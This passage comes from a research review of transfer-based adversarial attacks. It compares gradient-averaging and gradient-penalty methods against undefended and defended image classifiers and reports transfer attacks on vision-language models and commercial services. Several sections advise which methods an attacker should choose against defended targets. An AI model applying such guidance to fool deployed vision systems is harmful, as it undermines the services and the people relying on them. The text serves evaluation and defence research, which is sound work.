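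DIM is still the natural method to combine with PGN, because resizing each neighbour adds almost no computation. Methods that average over several copies add much more. For example, computing each of PGN's 40 gradients per step on five brightness levels would bring the full attack to 2,000 gradients.

The harm from TIM seems to come from blurring the gradient instead of shifting the image. Li and colleagues found that shifting the image works better. This helps explain why translation is among the strongest transformations in Zhao and colleagues' study, while the blurred version in the benchmark averages 47.9% on convolutional networks, slightly below MI-FGSM.

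The gains from changing the surrogate's backward pass, as SGM does, also overlap with PGN's. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and five undefended targets, Ge and colleagues' results average 58.6% for MI-FGSM, 68.4% for MI-FGSM with SGM, 80.3% for PGN and 81.9% for PGN with SGM. SGM therefore adds almost ten points to MI-FGSM but fewer than two to PGN. It is still worth including because it needs no extra gradients.

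More transformations don't always help. In TA-Bench, adding brightness scaling to the combined attack lowered its average success rate from 57.6% to 56.9%, and then adding Admix lowered it to 55.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that too many simultaneous changes produce images unlike those in the surrogate's training data.

Some input transformations now outperform all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark. OPS, which applies random transformations and also samples random perturbations around the adversarial example, averages 98.7% on the convolutional networks and 94.8% on the transformers. NCS, the best gradient-based attack, is 13 points behind on transformers. The success of OPS is further evidence for combining input transformations with neighbour sampling. However, the benchmark doesn't include how much computation OPS uses, so some of its lead may also come from computing more gradients.

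### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks succeed far less often than untargeted ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the average targeted success rate of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM never reached 3%. A version that looks ahead along only the most recent gradient reached 9.4%. Unlike the other two, it kept improving with more steps, possibly because a targeted attack needs a more accurate direction.

Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps from ResNet-50, but included none of the neighbourhood-averaging or gradient-norm attacks. The untargeted ranking of those attacks may not hold for targeted ones, since it did not for input transformations. OPS beats L2T, which learns a combination of transformations at each step, by five points in untargeted attacks on the convolutional networks. In targeted attacks on the same networks, L2T averages 82.8% and OPS 24.3%.

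The closest evidence on flatness comes from SASD-WS, which trains the surrogate with sharpness-aware minimisation and distillation before running a targeted attack. It averaged 76.0% on the three convolutional networks and 38.0% on the four transformers, the best overall result among the ensemble attacks in the benchmark. However, its training promotes flatness in the surrogate's weights, and distillation and an approximate ensemble of pruned networks may also contribute to the result. It is still unknown whether PGN or NCS would do well in targeted attacks.

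## Defended models and deployed systems

The targets in the previous section had no defences against adversarial examples. Papers on gradient averaging and gradient penalties usually also report results on defended models, including some of their largest gains. These gains are more impressive against some defences than others.

### The defences

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. The ordinary version generates these examples against the network being trained and updates them as its weights change. This takes a lot of computation, and the resulting network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than one trained without adversarial examples.

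Ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues published in 2018, also uses adversarial examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The usual targets are the Inception-v3 networks Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 and the Inception-ResNet-v2 network IncRes-v2ens.

It is a weak and dated defence. By 2021, Wang and He could fool these three models 92% to 96% of the time by combining VNI-FGSM with three input transformations and four surrogates. MI-FGSM, which does not sample neighbours, reached 87% to 91% with the same transformations and surrogates.

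Other defences process the image before classifying it. The simplest compress it, reduce the number of bits per pixel, or resize and pad it at random. Purifiers, such as HGD and NRP, are networks that try to remove the perturbation. HGD, a denoiser, took first place among the defences in the NIPS 2017 contest. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and the perturbation together.

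Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. It can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length will change the answer. On ImageNet that length is typically a few units at most, while a perturbation of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image can have a length of 24. A successful transfer attack with a perturbation that long therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee.

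### Results on ensemble-trained models

In Wang and He's study, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate against the ensemble-trained model Inc-v3ens3 from 13.1% to 32.8%, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The average over all 12 pairs of surrogate and ensemble-trained target rose from 14.8% to 35.0%. This 20-point gain is about the same as on undefended models, but here it more than doubles the success rate.

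Ge and colleagues measured 64.6% for PGN on Inc-v3ens3 and 22.6% for MI-FGSM. Their MI-FGSM result is almost ten points higher than Wang and He's for the same surrogate and budget, so PGN's figure belongs beside the others from its own study. These are the averages from that study, over 12 pairs of each kind:

| Attack | Undefended targets | Ensemble-trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.3 | 17.1 |
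| NI-FGSM | 55.5 | 16.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 71.1 | 36.8 |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.2 | 26.5 |
| RAP | 79.7 | 42.7 |
| PGN | 86.6 | 62.1 |

PGN's lead over RAP grows from 7 points on undefended targets to 19 on ensemble-trained ones. EMI-FGSM, which samples along a line, beats VMI-FGSM, which samples random neighbours, on undefended models but trails it by ten points on ensemble-trained ones. Random neighbours also worked better on vision transformers, which, like ensemble-trained models, differ considerably from the surrogate.

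With three surrogates, PGN's advantage over EMI-FGSM nearly disappears on undefended ResNets, where the two attacks are within two points. On the ensemble-trained models, PGN still averages 84.7%, compared with 54.1% for EMI-FGSM. An attacker who expects a defended target therefore has more reason to use PGN, despite its 400 gradient evaluations.

PGN's success still depends heavily on the surrogate model. Its examples fool Inc-v3ens3 63.1% of the time when made on ResNet-101, but only 33.7% of the time when made on the smaller ResNet-18.

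### The penalty's contribution

The gradient-norm penalty alone accounts for very little of PGN's success on these models. When Ge and colleagues added the penalty to MI-FGSM without sampling neighbours, average success on the three ensemble-trained targets rose from 19.1% to 20.4%, compared with 58.5% for the full attack. Across the six attacks they added it to, the penalty raised success on individual ensemble-trained targets by 0 to 6.6 points. Their experiment with a very short downhill step covered only undefended models, so it is unclear how much the penalty adds on defended targets once the attack samples neighbours.

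Wu and colleagues found a much larger benefit for GNP. They added it to a combination of DIM and TIM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, and attacked the three ensemble-trained models and three image-processing defences (JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and NRP). GNP raised the success rate by 11 to 14 percentage points against each target, and raised the average from 47.3% to 60.5%.

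Their attack ran for 100 steps instead of ten, and GNP doubled the number of gradients, which may explain part of the difference. The stronger baseline may also matter. If an attack already fools a model about half the time, many of the remaining images are probably close to being misclassified, so a small improvement can affect more of them. Ge and colleagues' results fit this idea. The penalty added only 1.3 points to MI-FGSM but about four to VMI-FGSM and five to RAP, which both started from higher success rates on these targets.

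### Input transformations on defended targets

Input transformations help more on ensemble-trained models than on undefended ones. Blurring the gradient with TIM made PGN less successful on undefended models but raised its average success rate on ensemble-trained ones from 58.5% to 73.7%. Using random resizing and padding instead raised it to 71.9%.

Transformations can also replace much of the neighbour sampling. In Wang and He's tests, examples crafted on Inception-v3 using MI-FGSM with three transformations fooled Inc-v3ens3 64.1% of the time, using 50 gradients per image. PGN reached 64.6% with 400 gradients per image. The figures come from different studies, but plain MI-FGSM did worse in Wang and He's tests than in the PGN study, so the comparison probably doesn't favour MI-FGSM with transformations.

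Variance tuning still improves this combination, raising the average success rate over the 12 ensemble-trained pairs from 67.0% to 76.4%. It added only three points on undefended models, where success was already above 80%.

### Defences that process the image

Ge and colleagues also used examples made jointly on three Inception-family networks to attack nine other defences, most of which process the image. PGN's average success rate was 77.1%, compared with 69.9% for RAP, 61.6% for EMI-FGSM and 54.9% for VMI-FGSM. On seven of the defences, PGN led VMI-FGSM by 18 to 33 points. Its lead was only six points on NRP, where it reached 51.3%, and ten on randomised smoothing, where it reached 45.2%.

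These are not nine independent tests. Wang and He used the same list of defences and placed five of them in front of a single classifier, Inc-v3ens3. Their results therefore show what each kind of processing does to an attack. The table gives success rates for VMI-FGSM with three input transformations, from Inception-v3:

| Processing in front of Inc-v3ens3 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6 |
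| JPEG compression | 82.2 |
| ComDefend (compression by a neural network) | 86.0 |
| Feature distillation (modified JPEG) | 78.4 |
| Fewer bits per pixel | 59.1 |
| NRP | 60.2 |

JPEG compression and ComDefend caused the classifier to make more mistakes. Compression can itself cause mistakes, and a plain count of misclassifications includes them, so a high success rate against either defence is poor evidence of a strong attack.

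### Why a wider neighbourhood may help

For both VMI-FGSM and PGN, success against ensemble-trained models was still rising at the radius where success against undefended models peaked. Neither team proposes or tests an explanation for this pattern.

Their curves show that success against undefended models falls as the radius grows further. Success against these models is already high, which leaves less room for improvement, but this doesn't explain the fall because it would only make the curve level off.

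One possibility is that wide averaging removes something that undefended models share with the surrogate and adversarially trained models don't. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has three parts: a slow trend that all models share, a fast ripple peculiar to the surrogate, and a wave of intermediate frequency that only undefended models share. Averaging over ±ζ multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\sin(\omega\zeta)/(\omega\zeta)$. With frequencies of 50 for the ripple and 5 for the intermediate wave, the remaining sizes are:

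| Radius | Fast ripple | Intermediate wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 96% |
| 0.5 | Under 1% | 24% |

The wider radius nearly eliminates the ripple, which helps against any target. It also removes most of the intermediate wave, which helps further against an adversarially trained target but hurts against an undefended one. The best radius is therefore larger for the defended target.

This remains conjecture, although TIM's results give it some indirect support. With MI-FGSM, blurring the gradient raised the average success rate on ensemble-trained models from 18.5% to 26.9%, but barely changed it on undefended models, from 48.6% to 48.9%. However, TIM removes fine detail from the perturbation, while neighbour averaging removes rapid variation in the loss as the image changes, and one effect does not necessarily produce the other.

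Another explanation, also untested, is that adversarial training shifts a model's loss surface further from the surrogate's. An adversarial example would then need a wider flat region to keep its loss high on the defended model.

A third explanation is that averaging over noisy neighbours favours adversarial examples that still work after noise is added. This applies only to defences that add noise to the image, such as randomised smoothing and DiffPure. Ensemble-trained models don't alter the image, so it can't explain the results of the radius experiments.

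Researchers could test the first explanation by measuring how well the surrogate's averaged gradient matches the gradients of undefended and adversarially trained targets at several radii. If the explanation is correct, the match should peak at a larger radius for the adversarially trained models. The 2018 vr-IGSM paper reports similar measurements, but only on undefended models.

### Stronger defences

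*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) argues that researchers have tested recent black-box attacks mainly against weak defences. It finds that the conclusions of earlier benchmarks do not hold on more robust models, such as those on the RobustBench leaderboard of defended classifiers.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes an adversarially trained classifier, three purifiers and randomised smoothing. Its success rates, with an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate, are:

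| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 27.4 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| GNP | 41.2 | 27.8 | 25.5 | 59.3 | 14.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.9 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 |
| RAP | 42.9 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 65.6 | 21.0 |
| NCS | 47.6 | 41.2 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| PGN | 49.0 | 42.3 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
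| GRA | 49.7 | 43.1 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

The 40% in the first column probably includes many images that the classifier already got wrong before the attack. I-FGSM transfers worst of all to undefended models, yet it gets almost the same figure here as MI-FGSM. Such errors would be typical of ordinary adversarial training. Ensemble-trained models have much lower error rates, since I-FGSM fooled them no more than 12% of the time in the tests by Ge and colleagues.

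If the classifier misclassified 38% of the original images, PGN's 49.0% would mean that it changed about 18% of the correct answers, and MI-FGSM's 40.6% would mean that it changed about 4%. These shares depend on the true error rate, but at any plausible value PGN leaves most of the correct answers intact.

This is a poor result for such a large perturbation. Adversarial training on ImageNet commonly uses a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the one used here.

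Compared with MI-FGSM, PGN adds 8 points on the adversarially trained model and 15 on randomised smoothing, but 57 on HGD and 31 on DiffPure. Neighbourhood sampling therefore remains useful against purifiers but loses most of its benefit against adversarial training. GNP adds 8 points on HGD and less than 1 on each of the other four defences. Wu and colleagues reported a 13-point gain for GNP on NRP, compared with 0.8 in the benchmark.

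The NRP results need the same caution as the compression results. MI-FGSM succeeds 58.5% of the time against NRP, compared with an average of 49.6% against the undefended convolutional networks, so either the purifier damages the images or the classifier behind it is easy to fool.

NCS is well ahead of PGN on undefended models and on HGD but slightly behind it on adversarial training and randomised smoothing. On those two defences, the four attacks that sample random neighbours rank by the size of their usual neighbourhoods, from largest to smallest: GRA ($3.5\epsilon$), PGN ($3\epsilon$), NCS ($2\epsilon$) and VMI-FGSM ($1.5\epsilon$). This agrees with the radius experiments, but the attacks differ in other ways, and the top three are within about two points of one another.

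OPS, the input transformation attack that also samples random perturbations, leads on all five defences. Its lead over PGN is 12 points on the adversarially trained model, 27 on randomised smoothing and 44 on DiffPure. The benchmark doesn't list how many gradients OPS computes, so extra computation may explain some of the lead. Even so, the other attacks had not reached the limit of what transfer can achieve against these defences.

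### Robust targets in TransferBench

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tests attacks that use several surrogates and then refine the image by querying the target a few times. The benchmark has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which vary in how similar the surrogates are to the target. Some settings include robust targets.

The existing attacks did worse than simple baselines, such as weighting every surrogate equally. Refining the image with queries helped little or not at all, and it was better to query the target only to check whether an attempt had succeeded. In their presentation, Brau and colleagues describe attacking robust models as "still an open problem".

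TransferBench does not isolate the effect of neighbourhood averaging or a gradient-norm penalty, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether either helps against a robust target. In its most relevant finding, Brau and colleagues attribute most of the apparent gains to the surrogates' similarity to the target, not to the design of the attack. Success dropped sharply when the surrogates came from different model families.

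If the same is true of attacks with one surrogate, an attacker targeting an adversarially trained model may gain more by using an adversarially trained surrogate than by improving the gradient on an ordinary one. The 2025 study of transparency and security mentioned earlier supports this, since attackers did much more damage when they could choose a defended surrogate. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues can't test this for PGN or NCS because its single-surrogate comparison uses an undefended ResNet-50.

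### Vision-language models

Wang and He tested VMI-FGSM only on image classifiers, as did Wu and colleagues with GNP and Ge and colleagues with PGN. The success rates in the 2026 benchmark are also for classifiers. These studies therefore give no direct evidence on how well the three attacks work against vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text.

The usual attack on these models has a different goal, which *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes as changing a source image so that the model interprets it as a target image. The surrogates are several vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers representing its content. As in attacks on classifiers, the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount.

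An attacker could apply neighbourhood averaging here by replacing the classification loss with a measure of the similarity between the encoders' outputs for the two images, then averaging the gradient of that measure with respect to the pixels over noisy copies. But this attack is targeted, and the rankings of PGN, NCS and the other methods come from untargeted attacks.

Success is also harder to define for a vision-language model, which can describe the same image in many ways, than for a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels. If the source image shows a dog and the target is a car, the answer "a wolf" is wrong but doesn't achieve the attacker's goal. The answer "a vehicle" might count as a success under one rule and a failure under another, so success rates from studies with different rules aren't comparable.

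The closest test of a flatness-based attack is in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), where Chen, Zhang and colleagues look for adversarial examples that lie in a flat region and close to a local optimum of every surrogate. They report larger improvements on adversarially trained models than on others, and a successful attack on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Their method combines flatness with several surrogates, so the result doesn't show that flatness was responsible. Google has since replaced the models behind Bard.

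More recent work reports attacks on newer systems using other methods. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) strengthens transfer attacks on large vision-language models. It cites an earlier attack whose title claims a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken. Transfer attacks can therefore reach commercial models, but neither title mentions gradient averaging or a gradient penalty.

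### Commercial image services

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) reports a test on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service. The attack was DRA, the surrogate fine-tuning method, which belongs to neither family. It generated the adversarial examples on ResNet-50 without querying the service.

Google Cloud Vision doesn't use the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so the researchers treated labels with similar meanings as the same. They report high success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks. In two targeted examples, corn was among the service's top five labels for images of a hamster and an arctic fox.

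This criterion requires judgement about which labels are similar enough. If the service labels a picture of a terrier "dog", a strict comparison of names would count the attack as successful even though the label is correct. A test of PGN or VMI-FGSM on such a service would need to set the rules for matching labels in advance. It would also need to record the labels given to the unaltered images, so that the service's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.
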